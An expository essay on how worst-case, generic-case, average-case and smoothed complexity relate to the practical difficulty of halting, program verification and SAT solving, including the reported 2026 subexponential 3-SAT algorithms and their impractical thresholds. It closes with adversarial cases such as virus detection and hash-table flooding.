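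Generic-case complexity measures how hard a problem is on a generic set of inputs. On the remaining inputs, an algorithm may answer "unknown" or run forever, but it must never give a wrong answer. Average-case complexity also counts the running time on the rare hard inputs, so a few extremely slow ones can make the average very high. Generic-case complexity comes from group theory, a branch of algebra in which many problems are undecidable. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2007) recounts that people developing software for such problems in the 1990s noticed that simple strategies often worked well in practice.

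The Post correspondence problem shows how an undecidable problem can be easy in this sense. The input is a list of pairs of words, and the question is whether we can choose pairs from the list, with repeats allowed, so that the first words joined together spell the same as the second words. With the pairs (a, ab) and (bb, b), the answer is yes, because a + bb and ab + b both spell abb. No algorithm answers the question for every list. But in the first pair of any solution, one word must be the beginning of the other, so the answer is no for any list without such a pair.

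This simple check settles almost every random list, though difficult lists still exist. Gilman and colleagues bound the chance that it fails on a random list of n pairs with words of up to n letters. For n = 20 and a two-letter alphabet, the bound is about 1 in 2,500, and it shrinks exponentially as n grows.

### A random walk off the tape

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove a similar result for the halting problem, first published in 2006. Their machines use a tape that has a left end and extends infinitely to the right. A machine starts on the leftmost cell, with 0 in every cell. For each of its n states and each of the symbols 0 and 1, a table gives the next state (possibly a special halt state), the symbol to write and the direction to move. The table has 2n entries with 4(n + 1) possibilities each, so there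 are (4(n + 1))^(2n) machines. If a machine tries to move left from the leftmost cell, it falls off the tape and its computation ends without reaching the halt state.

The algorithm runs the machine until it halts, falls off the tape or returns to a state it has already been in. One of these must happen within n steps, because there are only n states. The algorithm outputs "halts" if the machine halts, "never halts" if it falls off the tape, and "unknown" if it repeats a state.

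To see why "unknown" becomes rare, imagine filling in the table by rolling dice, with each entry rolled only when the machine first uses it. Whenever the machine enters a new state, we roll a new entry, so the machine is equally likely to move left or right. As long as it keeps entering new states, it moves along the tape like a random walk, in which a coin toss decides each step. George Pólya's theorem on random walks implies that such a walk eventually falls off the edge with probability 1. Half of all walks fall off on the first step. After 100 steps about 8% are still on the tape, and after 10,000 steps about 0.8%.

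The machine also has to fall off before it repeats a state. With a million states, the chance of a repeat within the first 100 steps is about 0.5%. We can therefore make "unknown" as rare as we like by first choosing a number of steps in which nearly every random walk falls off, and then choosing n so large that hardly any machine repeats a state within that many steps.

The share of "unknown" answers falls slowly, roughly in proportion to one over the fourth root of the number of states. It is about 22% for machines with 100 states and still about 2.6% for machines with a million. The decline is slow because a random machine with n states typically repeats a state after roughly √n steps, and the share of walks still on the tape after k steps falls only in proportion to 1/√k.

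So halting is easy to decide for almost all of these machines because almost all of them crash. Hamkins and Miasnikov don't count a crash as halting, but if they did, almost every machine would halt. Other undecidable problems, such as whether a machine halts on only finitely many inputs, become easy for the same reason. A typical machine crashes after reading only the beginning of a long input, so it crashes on all longer inputs too.

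### How much depends on the edge

The argument still works if the machine has more symbols or several tapes, as long as the tapes have an edge. It also works for a machine that moves around an infinite plane and stops at a single broken cell, because a random walk in two dimensions also reaches every cell eventually. A random walk in three dimensions may never reach a given cell.

A machine can't fall off a tape that is infinite in both directions. For machines with this kind of tape, Hamkins and Miasnikov could show only that an algorithm can decide whether a machine halts for about 13.5% (1/e²) of large machines. These machines never halt because their tables never mention the halt state. *Generic case completeness* (2016) still lists as an open problem whether some algorithm can decide halting for almost all machines with a two-way tape. The busy beaver researchers settled every five-state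 machine on such a tape, but that doesn't show what happens as the number of states grows.

Numbering the states differently can also reverse the result. In *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines*, Rybalov (2017) considers machines whose first few states can't lead to states with large numbers. Every Turing machine has an equivalent of this form, so the restriction doesn't exclude any computation. But a random machine now has few states to choose from at the start, so it may repeat one before it reaches the edge of the tape. Rybalov proves that no algorithm decides halting on any generic set of these machines, whether or not the tape has an edge.

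Rybalov proved in 2007 that no algorithm settles halting for all but an exponentially small share of machines, whatever the tape, so the limit applies even to the original machines. It holds because each machine has many copies among the larger ones. For example, if a machine M has five states, adding states that it never reaches, with arbitrary table entries, produces a larger machine that behaves exactly like M. Only ten entries have to match M's table, so these copies make up a share of 1/(4(n + 1))^10 of all n-state machines.

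Suppose an algorithm failed on at most 1/2^n of the n-state machines. For n = 100, that fraction is about 10,000 times smaller than the share of copies of M, so the algorithm would have to succeed on at least one copy. We could run it on all the copies in parallel until it gave an answer for one, and that answer would also tell us whether M halts. The same method would work for machines of any size, given a large enough n, so we could decide the halting problem. This doesn't contradict the theorem about machines that fall off the tape, because the share of "unknown" answers in that theorem shrinks much more slowly.

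*Generically undecidable and hard problems* (2024) calls this use of copies cloning. Myasnikov and Rybalov's *Generic complexity of undecidable problems* (2008) proves a counterpart of Rice's theorem for these very large sets of inputs and describes natural problems that are undecidable on every generic set.

### From Turing machines to programming languages

In real programming languages, as with Turing machines, the answer can depend on irrelevant details. A random string of characters is almost never a valid C++ program. If we count invalid programs as ones that don't halt, an algorithm can decide halting for almost every string by trying to compile it. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, calls such cases "an anomaly stealing the result" and includes the machines that fall off the tape among them.

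Valmari also invents a language called SpaciousC++. If the first half of a program's characters are spaces, the program runs as ordinary C++, and otherwise it halts at once. Programmers could still write any C++ program by putting enough spaces in front of it, but almost every program in the language would halt immediately.

The answer also depends on whether we ask if a program halts without input or if it halts when given its own file as input. Suppose that a compiler stops reading at the end of a complete program and ignores whatever follows. Most long files are then short programs followed by junk. If the programs run without input, a table of answers for the short programs can therefore settle any share of the files short of all of them. (Such a table exists, but nobody may know how to fill it in.) If each program receives its own file, the junk becomes part of the input. Valmari proves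 that every checker then fails on at least a fixed share of the files, for infinitely many file sizes.

Valmari's main result for C++ leaves out comments, since almost all long C++ programs contain them and they have no effect. It considers pairs of a program and an input file, run on a computer with unlimited memory, and measures a pair's size in total bytes. For every sound checker that always finishes, some pairs halt but get the answer "unknown", and the share of such pairs doesn't shrink to zero as pairs get larger. The same is true of pairs that never halt.

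The proof for pairs that halt constructs a program that runs the checker. The program reads its input as a number x, a guess at how many pairs of size n halt even though the checker answers "unknown", where n is the combined size of the program itself and its input. It counts the pairs of size n for which the checker answers "halts" and adds x. It then simulates all pairs of size n in parallel until that many have halted, and then halts too.

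If the guess were right, the total would equal the number of pairs that halt, so the program would reach it and halt. The program and its input would then be one of the halting pairs, so their simulated run would have to finish before the real one does. This is impossible because a simulation takes at least as long as the run it imitates. So every guess is wrong. An input of m bytes can express every number from 0 to 256^m − 1, so the true count must be at least 256^m.

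This lower bound is an extremely small share of all pairs. If the program, including the checker, took up only 1,000 bytes, the bound would be less than 1 in 10^2410. A real verifier is far longer, so its bound would be even smaller. The true share of hard pairs may be much larger, but the theorem gives an engineer no reason to expect to encounter a hard pair.

### Definitions that don't depend on the language

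Astor (2014), in *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness*, points out that renumbering the inputs can turn a negligible set into a generic one. If an algorithm settles a problem on any infinite set of inputs that a computer can list, some numbering gives that set density 1. Astor therefore proposes four definitions that hold up under every computable renumbering. The halting problem and every other non-trivial semantic property remain undecidable under all four.

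Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, instead consider only languages in which translating a program from any other language adds at most a fixed number of characters. This excludes SpaciousC++ because its programs are twice as long. They show that in such a language, the share of programs of length up to n that halt doesn't approach any limit as n grows, so no single percentage describes how many programs halt, even approximately for large n.

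According to Valmari, the "most" in Calude and Stay's 2008 paper *Most programs stop quickly or never halt* depends on weighting running times so that the long ones carry very little total weight. The share of halting programs that take longer than k + c steps is then less than 1/2^k for every k, where c is a computable constant. This follows directly from the weights, because all the running times beyond k + c together carry less than 1/2^k. If every program counts equally, the wait can be much longer. Bienvenu and colleagues calculate how long it takes until all but a given share of the halting programs of length up to n have stopped, and the answer involves the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function.

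### Are random programs like real ones?

None of these theorems explains why verifiers succeed on real software. There are about 10^77 Turing machines with 20 states, so even a huge collection of useful ones would be a tiny fraction. An algorithm could therefore decide halting for almost all machines and still fail on every useful one. Conversely, the useful machines could all be easy even though halting is undecidable on every generic set of Rybalov's normalized machines.

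Density is more informative when the inputs really are random. Someone setting up a cryptographic system picks a key at random, so an attack that works on almost every key is a serious threat. Gilman and colleagues report that generic-case methods have helped break some systems. Programmers don't choose device drivers at random. A random machine table usually makes the machine crash within a few steps, and a programmer would discard a driver that did so.

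### Programs written for a reason

Another explanation, from the online essay *The halting problem is overstated*, is that programmers think their programs work, and so have an informal proof in mind. A compiler could in theory check that proof, unless it is wrong, in which case the program doesn't work. *Design, Implement and Verify* similarly argues that Rice's theorem doesn't prevent people from writing useful software, because developers work out why a program will do what they want while they are writing it, rather than picking an arbitrary program and then trying to prove that it does.

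Termination proofs fit this explanation well. People usually expect a loop to stop because some simple quantity runs out, so a tool that tries simple ranking functions has a good chance of finding the right one. The same search can also show that the expected reason is wrong, as Terminator did with the Windows driver that relied on every successful request delivering a byte.

But the essay's two cases leave out a third, in which the program works although its author has no proof that it does. For example, a function might take an even number greater than 2 and search for two primes that add up to it. A programmer could reasonably expect the search to succeed every time, since nobody has ever found an exception, but this is Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved. The essay's answer to such examples is to write the program so that it doesn't depend on the conjecture. A commenter adds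 that one should also rewrite any program whose proof needs transfinite induction, as the proof for Goodstein's program does. This is sensible advice for new code, but it doesn't show that existing code is easy to decide.

Turning a reason into a formal proof is also hard. The essay acknowledges this, and that attempts to formalise published mathematics have sometimes exposed errors. Programmers rarely write their reasons down in a form that a tool can use, so the tool has to rediscover them, and even a short proof can take a very long time to find. In a large system, there may be no single person who knows why all of it works. Some programmers, such as malware writers, may also want their programs to be hard to analyse.

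The hypothesis is therefore plausible, but it is hard to test without defining which programs people would write. A doctoral student in program verification said in an online discussion that the field's problems are in general as hard as the halting problem, so researchers routinely assume that they are dealing with programs that people are likely to write and would want to run. Yet the field had no recognised standard for what makes a program "human-writable". The student thought it needed a formal model, so that researchers could predict whether a method would work before building it, but expected such a model to be hard to publish.

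Another participant doubted that any general definition would work, because somebody might write even the strangest program as part of a security exploit. They suggested using a real collection of software instead, such as everything in version 5.0 of the Debian operating system. The verification competition's tasks are such a collection, though a less representative one. Nobody seems to have produced an accepted definition since.

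A collection would allow a direct test of the hypothesis. Researchers could pick functions from it at random and run a verifier on each. When the verifier failed, they could ask the function's developers why they expect it to work and give the verifier that reason as a hint. If the hypothesis is right, the verifier should then prove most of these functions correct or find bugs in them. If many remained unsettled even with good hints, the success of verifiers on other code would need a different explanation.

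## Does worst-case hardness predict how hard practical problems are?

Random programs are a poor guide to whether real programs are decidable. Similar doubts apply to running time for problems that an algorithm can always decide. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula of true/false variables can be made true by some choice of values. Every known algorithm for SAT takes an impractically long time on some formulas. Yet many verifiers, including CBMC, translate a program into a SAT formula and pass it to a SAT solver.

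### From programs to formulas

A SAT formula is usually a list of clauses. Each clause joins literals (variables or their negations) with "or". An assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal in every clause true. In 3-SAT, each clause has three literals.

To check a program, the verifier describes it as a circuit of logic gates and introduces a variable for each gate's output. For a gate that computes z = x or y, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives three clauses: "not x or z", "not y or z" and "x or y or not z". All three hold exactly when z has the right value. If the program asserts that z is true, the verifier adds the clause "not z" to search only for runs in which the assertion fails. The four clauses have one solution, with x, y and z all false, which gives an input that triggers the bug. If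 they had no solution, the assertion could never fail.

Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 160 gates, and the verifier copies a loop's body once for each iteration it checks, so formulas from real software can have millions of variables.

SAT is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For SAT, the proof is a satisfying assignment. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Stephen Cook proved this for SAT in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently proved a similar result. Cook's proof resembles what a software verifier does, because it turns the proof-checking program into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the program accepts some proof. A polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Whether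 such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, the hardest formula of each size. De Haan, Kanj and Szeider point out in *On the Subexponential-Time Complexity of CSP* (2015) that NP-complete problems differ in how hard they are in practice, and that the theory of NP-completeness doesn't explain these differences.

### How a solver works

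A formula with n variables has 2^n assignments, so trying them all is hopeless beyond a few dozen variables. Most modern solvers guess the value of a variable, work out what follows, and learn a new clause whenever they reach a contradiction. Here is a formula with four variables:

```
1.  not a  or  b
2.  not b  or  c
3.  not b  or  not c
4.  a      or  d
5.  b      or  not d
```

Suppose the solver guesses that a is true. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, and clause 2 forces c to be true. This violates clause 3. Working out forced values is called propagation, and it takes up most of a solver's time.

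A simple search would now go back and try a = false. A modern solver first looks for the cause of the conflict. If b is true, clause 2 requires c to be true and clause 3 requires it to be false, so b can't be true, whatever the value of a. The solver adds "not b" to the formula as a sixth clause and undoes its guess about a.

With b false, clause 1 forces a to be false and clause 4 forces d to be true, which violates clause 5. The solver has reached this contradiction without guessing, so the formula has no solution. In total, it made one guess to rule out all 16 assignments. Learning a clause helps more in a large formula. If these five clauses were part of a formula with a million other variables, the learned clause would hold for every combination of their values, and the solver would never have to repeat this reasoning.

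The solver obtained "not b" by combining clauses 2 and 3, which disagree only about c. This step is called resolution, and repeating it can produce every clause that such a solver learns from a conflict. A record of the learned clauses therefore serves as a proof that the formula has no solution. According to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, main-track solvers in this annual contest must supply a certificate for either answer, and a separate program checks the certificate.

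### What solvers can and cannot do

The rules for the 2026 contest provided for 300 to 600 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds for each. The winner of the main track solved 276, as SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports. The parallel solver Mallob solved 300 in 1,000 seconds each on 32 processor cores, and 301 in 200 seconds each on 800 cores. The second run had five times as much processor time per formula but solved only one more, which suggests that most of the remaining formulas were far out of reach. (Cores that share work do lose some time coordinating.)

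These numbers don't measure the share of everyday formulas a solver can handle, because organisers look for formulas that distinguish between good solvers. In 2026, a related contest for formulas with linear inequalities limited the number of easy formulas it included. Its organisers admit in CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* that "giving a definition of 'easy' is not so easy", since a formula is only easy for a particular algorithm.

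The pigeonhole principle shows how much the algorithm matters. For example, 21 pigeons can't fit into 20 holes with at most one in each. A formula that encodes such a placement has a variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole. For each pigeon, a clause requires it to be in some hole, and for each hole and each two pigeons, a clause requires that they aren't both in it. This takes only 420 variables and 4,221 clauses. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of steps in any resolution proof of the principle grows exponentially with the number of holes. A solver that only learns by resolution can't avoid this, and such solvers do get stuck on pigeonhole formulas of modest size.

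People see the answer at once by counting. Because the pigeons are interchangeable, a solver can also add clauses that rule out all but one of many equivalent arrangements, a technique called symmetry breaking. The 2026 main-track winner combined the conventional solver Kissat with the symmetry-breaking tool Satsuma.

Haken's theorem is a good predictor of practical difficulty because it concerns a specific method and specific formulas that people can write down. An engineer could run into these formulas by asking whether 21 tasks fit into 20 time slots. The engineer couldn't predict the difficulty from NP-completeness, because it doesn't identify any particular formulas as hard.

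### Why are industrial formulas often easy?

Researchers have proposed several explanations based on the structure of the formulas. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman introduced "backdoors", small sets of variables that, once set correctly, let simple propagation solve the rest of the formula. They found a backdoor of 12 variables in a planning formula with nearly 7,000. Twelve variables have only 4,096 combinations of values, but which twelve to pick isn't known in advance.

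Another explanation is that industrial formulas fall into loosely connected parts, much as programs consist of functions. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) gives a simple example of why this helps. If 100 variables form two groups of 50 with no clause in common, a solver can solve each group separately, which takes 2 × 2^50 trials instead of 2^100. A measure called treewidth extends this idea to groups that share some variables. A known algorithm takes time exponential only in the treewidth, so it can handle very large formulas if their treewidth is small.

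Measurements show that industrial formulas with clearer groups tend to be easier. But Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia proved in 2016 that random formulas with the same kind of grouping can still require exponentially long resolution proofs, so grouping alone can't be the reason. There is also a selection effect, because developers have tuned their solvers on industrial formulas for decades, and engineers who get no answer often rewrite the problem until they get one. No single measure yet reliably predicts whether a solver will succeed.

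### Average-case complexity

An alternative to worst-case analysis is to average over all inputs, including the rare hard ones that generic-case results ignore. Levin founded this theory of average-case complexity in the 1980s. Under his definition, an algorithm that takes t(x) steps on an input x of length |x| is polynomial on average if, for some ε > 0, the average of t(x)^ε / |x| stays below a fixed bound.

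Levin's definition includes the exponent ε because a plain average depends too much on the machine. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on nearly all inputs of length n, but 2^n steps on one input in 2^n. Its average is about n + 1 steps. A slower type of computer might need the square of the number of steps. It would then take 4^n steps on the bad input, and the average would be more than 2^n. Squaring the number of steps shouldn't turn an easy problem into a hard one, and setting ε = 1/2 in Levin's definition undoes the squaring, so the algorithm counts as polynomial on average on both computers.

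Whether a problem is easy on average can also depend on the probability distribution chosen for the inputs. In 1979 Allen Goldberg showed that a simple search procedure solves SAT in polynomial time on average for certain random formulas. In one version, each variable appears in a clause plain, negated or not at all, with equal probability. John Franco and Marvin Paull soon pointed out that guessing would do just as well, because almost any assignment satisfies such a formula. With 100 variables, a clause has about 67 entries, and any given assignment fails to satisfy it with probability (2/3)^100, or about 1 in 400 quadrillion.

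At the other extreme, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi showed in 1992 that the average case is as bad as the worst case under a distribution that gives higher probability to inputs with short descriptions. "The input of length n on which this algorithm is slowest" is a short description, so the worst input gets at least a fixed share of the total probability of inputs of that length. No computer can calculate this distribution exactly, but it shows that calling a problem "hard on average" means little without specifying the distribution of inputs.

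### Random 3-SAT

In the most widely studied distribution, every clause has three different variables, chosen at random, and each has a 50% chance of being negated. The ratio of clauses to variables largely determines how hard the formula is. When the ratio is low, there are many solutions and a solver soon finds one, and when it is very high, guesses quickly lead to contradictions. In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found that the hardest formulas lie in between, at a ratio of about 4.3, where about half of them have a solution. Later estimates suggest that this ratio approaches about 4.27 as the number of variables grows.

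A short calculation shows why random formulas must become unsolvable as clauses are added. A random clause rules out one of the eight combinations of values for its three variables, so each assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. With n variables and m clauses, the expected number of solutions is 2^n × (7/8)^m. Above about 5.19 clauses per variable, this tends to zero as n grows, so almost no such formula has a solution. The real threshold is lower, at about 4.27, because between these two ratios a few formulas with huge numbers of solutions keep the average up, although almost all the others have none.

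For decades nobody could prove that the threshold settles at a fixed value as n grows. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, reports that the mathematician Carenini proved this in 2026 for clauses of every length, and that an internal OpenAI model found another proof shortly afterwards. An earlier proof covered only long clauses. The theorem establishes that the threshold exists, but the estimate of 4.27 comes from experiments and a calculation method developed by physicists.

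Even solvers that can handle industrial formulas with millions of variables struggle to prove that a formula near the threshold has no solution when it has only a few hundred variables. Formulas that do have a solution are often easier for local search, which starts with a complete assignment and changes one variable at a time. *Advancing stochastic 3-SAT solvers by dissipating oversatisfied constraints* reports that one reason older local search programs get stuck is that they reach assignments that violate a few clauses and satisfy too many others more than once. The paper reports that a method that avoids this does much better on the hardest formulas. But local search can't prove that a formula has no solution, which a verifier must do to show that a program has no bug.

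### Smoothed analysis

The simplex method inspired a third way of measuring difficulty. It solves linear programming problems, which involve finding the largest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The inequalities describe a solid with flat faces, and the method moves from corner to corner, improving the value each time, until it can't improve it further. Verifiers use linear programming to find ranking functions, for instance.

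In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a distorted cube in n dimensions on which a standard version of the simplex method for linear programming visits all 2^n corners. In practice, simplex usually needs only a few steps per inequality. Leonid Khachiyan published a method in 1979 that always takes polynomial time, but it was much slower on real problems, so people kept using simplex. Comparing only their worst cases would have led people to choose the slower method.

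Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered an explanation in 2001. Take any input, add a little random noise to each of its numbers, and calculate the average running time over the noise. The smoothed complexity is the largest such average over all inputs. If σ is the size of the noise relative to the numbers in the problem, this is

max over x of the average of T(x + σ·noise),

where T is the running time. With σ = 0 it is the worst case, and with very large σ the original input hardly matters, so it approaches an average case. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed complexity polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/σ. Klee and Minty's cube is therefore a fragile exception, since slight noise in its numbers destroys the long path.

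This explanation works well for measured data, such as prices or distances, which already contain some noise, but less well for verification. The numbers in a program's loop are exact, and changing "x − 1" to "x − 1.003" gives a different program. A SAT formula has no numerical noise, and replacing a single clause can change whether it is satisfiable.

### Why cryptography needs hard averages

Users pick their cryptographic keys at random, so a cryptosystem is insecure if most keys are easy to break, even if some keys would defeat every attacker.

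Cryptography's basic requirement is a one-way function, which is easy to compute, but for which no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces a given output, except for a negligible share of randomly chosen inputs. Multiplying two large random primes is a candidate. It is often easy to start factoring an arbitrary large number, since half of all numbers are even, so cryptographers choose the distribution that makes factoring as hard as possible. Factoring can also be written as a SAT formula that encodes the multiplication of two 1,024-bit numbers with the product fixed, leaving a solver to find the factors. The multiplication circuit has several million gates, comparable to a large industrial problem, but SAT solvers fail to find the factors.

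In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption system based on the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total, which is NP-complete. To let the recipient decrypt messages, however, they started with a list in which each number is larger than the sum of all earlier ones, which makes the problem easy, and then disguised the list. In 1982 Adi Shamir broke the system by finding a way to undo the disguise in polynomial time, even though the general problem is NP-complete.

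Worst-case hardness can predict average-case hardness if a proof links the two. Miklós Ajtai found such a link in 1996 for problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. He showed that an algorithm that solved random instances of one lattice problem would also solve every instance of another. But the second problem probably isn't NP-complete. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not, on its own, show that secure cryptography is possible, because NP-complete problems could be hard in the worst case and still easy for almost every input that anyone can generate.

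### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In all these examples, a problem's practical difficulty differs from its worst-case difficulty. In October 2026, the theory of worst-case difficulty changed greatly, but solvers stayed as fast as before.

Researchers had been improving the worst-case bound for 3-SAT for decades. John D. Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) mentions a 1985 algorithm that takes about 1.618^n steps for n variables, and the best deterministic bound before October 2026 was about 1.328^n. For 100 variables, that is about 10^12 steps, compared with about 10^30 for trying every assignment. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that such improvements have a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that, for some fixed δ > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. Hundreds of papers used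 the hypothesis to argue that other problems have no fast algorithm.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had found an algorithm that breaks this limit. Anthropic published another. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found it on 16 October without human input. Both companies checked their results in Lean. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo and Paturi helped check OpenAI's work before publication, and that Impagliazzo found the first version impossible to read.

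Both algorithms count the solutions of a formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there is one. Their running time is 2^(C·n·log log n/√(log n)) for some constant C. The fraction log log n/√(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below δn for any fixed δ > 0, but the fraction shrinks extremely slowly.

Dias and Lima explain one of OpenAI's methods with an example. It has two clauses, "x or y" and "y or z", and five solutions. The clauses share y, so we can't count the solutions for each one separately and multiply. The method replaces y in the second clause with a mixture, (1 − T)·y + T·z, where T is a number we can vary. We score each clause as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and extend the score to mixtures with the formula p + q − p·q for "p or q". For each of the eight assignments, we multiply the scores of the two clauses. Adding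 up the results gives 5 − 2T.

At T = 0, the total is the number we want. At T = 1, the second clause becomes "z or z", so the clauses no longer share a variable. The first has three solutions and the second has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total is linear in T, so if we also know that its slope is −2, we can work back from 3 at T = 1 to 5 at T = 0. The real algorithm does this with high-degree curves and many values of T. Each value splits a highly interconnected formula into smaller groups, but a limited amount of information still has to pass between them. Most of the computation goes into passing that information and computing slopes.

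### How large must a formula be?

This overhead makes the algorithms useless for any formula that a computer could store. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithms do anything except try every assignment. The best version tries every assignment for all formulas with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms.

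An algorithm can use the new method without gaining from it. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's proof for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable. The proof guarantees an improvement over exhaustive search only once the number of variables and clauses is more than a billion binary digits long.

Researchers have since simplified the proofs and lowered some of the thresholds. Cook points to a shorter version of OpenAI's proof by Shiva Kintali, posted on the day of the announcement. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's algorithm with help from Claude and calculated when it would overtake the best earlier algorithms, which are much faster than exhaustive search:

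| Task | Threshold as published | After Majdoddin's improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Counting solutions, 1 clause per variable | 2^33,858 clauses | about 2^420 clauses |
| Counting solutions, 4.26 clauses per variable | 2^552,042 clauses | about 2^10,766 clauses |
| 3-SAT with any number of clauses | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables | about 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables (estimate) |

Even the smallest threshold, 2^420, is about 10^126. The calculation also leaves out some lower-order costs, so the real thresholds are higher.

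The theoretical consequences were much larger. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extended the speed-up from 3-SAT to a general model of computation that can guess. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts how other assumptions were disproved in the same few weeks, including one about how long it takes to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero.

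But most results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis need only a small correction. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing it with a conjecture from 1990, which is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because n/√(log n) grows faster than n^(1−ε) for every such ε. Many problems that need more than 2^(δn) steps under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for small enough δ, still need more than 2^(n^0.99) steps under the 1990 conjecture.

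One result about SAT solvers themselves is also still supported. Before and during the search, many solvers set a single variable to true, propagate, and fix it as false if this leads to a contradiction. Järvisalo and Korhonen showed that doing this substantially faster in the worst case would give an algorithm that clearly beats 2^n for SAT with clauses of any length. The October algorithms only cover clauses of bounded length, and according to Brunner and colleagues, the question is still open for clauses of any length. Solvers still use the technique because it often speeds up work on real formulas.

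The October discoveries could still lead to a practical algorithm. Majdoddin proves, in a simplified cost model, that no algorithm built in the same grid-like way as Anthropic's can beat the earlier ones on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables, however much people improve its constants. The proof doesn't cover OpenAI's algorithm, but Majdoddin estimates that even with optimistic improvements, it would need about 2^370,000 variables to beat them. A practical version would therefore need a new idea, which no theorem rules out.

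## When do the hard cases turn up in practice?

Hard cases turn up most often when somebody gains from finding them. Results about average inputs and typical programs assume that nobody chooses the input to cause trouble, but attackers do. Hard cases also turn up in systems that handle so much varied input that rare events happen daily, and in tools that reason in an undecidable logic. Engineers usually respond by narrowing what the system accepts or limiting how long it may run, and seldom by solving the hard problem.

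### Virus detection

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, applied Turing's argument to programs that copy themselves into other programs. Suppose that `is_virus` always correctly determines whether a program infects others. Then somebody can write:

```
contrary():
    if is_virus(contrary):  stop
    else:                   infect another program
```

This program stops without infecting anything if `is_virus` classes it as a virus, and spreads if `is_virus` classes it as harmless. Either answer is wrong, so no perfect virus detector exists.

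As with the halting problem, a different detector can easily recognise this particular program. In 2000, David Chess and Steve White described a more troublesome virus that changes as it spreads. Each copy contains some detector, runs it on the copy's own code, and spreads only if the detector reports "harmless". When it spreads, it replaces the detector in the new copy with a randomly chosen program. Every detector is contained in some possible copy and is wrong about that copy. So no detector is right about every copy of this virus, although for each copy some detector gives the right answer.

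Virus writers can use simpler methods. Many scanners look for sequences of bytes that occur in known viruses, so an attacker can rewrite a virus until the sequence is gone. The attacker can also buy the scanner and test each new version against it before releasing one. The scanner's developers then add the released version to their list, and the attacker rewrites the virus again. Cohen's theorem implies that the developers can never end this cycle by building a perfect scanner, but the attacker's practical advantage comes from being able to test against the scanner before release.

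Attackers can hide harmful code more effectively by encrypting that part of the program and having it run only after a key arrives over the network. A scanner that has only the file can't tell what the encrypted part does without breaking the cipher. This difficulty is unrelated to undecidability, and it arises for nearly every key, not just a few contrived ones.

Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that the theorems require us to redefine the problem but don't make it hopeless. One way is to accept false alarms. A detector that flags every program able to change other files will catch any virus that spreads through files, but it will also flag text editors and installers. Another way is to run only programs with a digital signature from an approved developer, as many phones do. A computer can check a signature quickly and reliably, but it can't tell from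 the signature whether the developer is honest.

### Flooding a hash table

An attacker can also exploit algorithms that are fast on average but slow in the worst case. A hash table stores items in numbered buckets. A hash function computes a bucket number from each item's name, so a program looking for an item only has to search one bucket. If the names are spread evenly over enough buckets, each search takes a few steps. But if an attacker chooses names that all fall into the same bucket, the program has to compare each new name with all the earlier ones, so adding 10,000 items takes about 50 million comparisons.

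This almost never happens with ordinary names, but anyone who knows the hash function can look for names that collide. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, used collisions to attack Bro, a program that watches a network for intruders. They sent it carefully chosen packets, using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem. After six minutes, Bro was using all of its server's processing power and dropping up to 71% of the traffic it was supposed to inspect.

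The remedy is for the program to pick its hash function at random from a suitable family. If the family is "universal" and there are m buckets, any two different names fall into the same bucket with probability at most 1/m. An attacker who doesn't know which function the program picked can't prepare a collision. Average-case complexity usually depends on an assumption about the inputs, but here the program supplies the randomness, so the guarantee holds for every set of names fixed in advance. Crosby and Wallach found that universal hashing can be about as fast as the usual functions.

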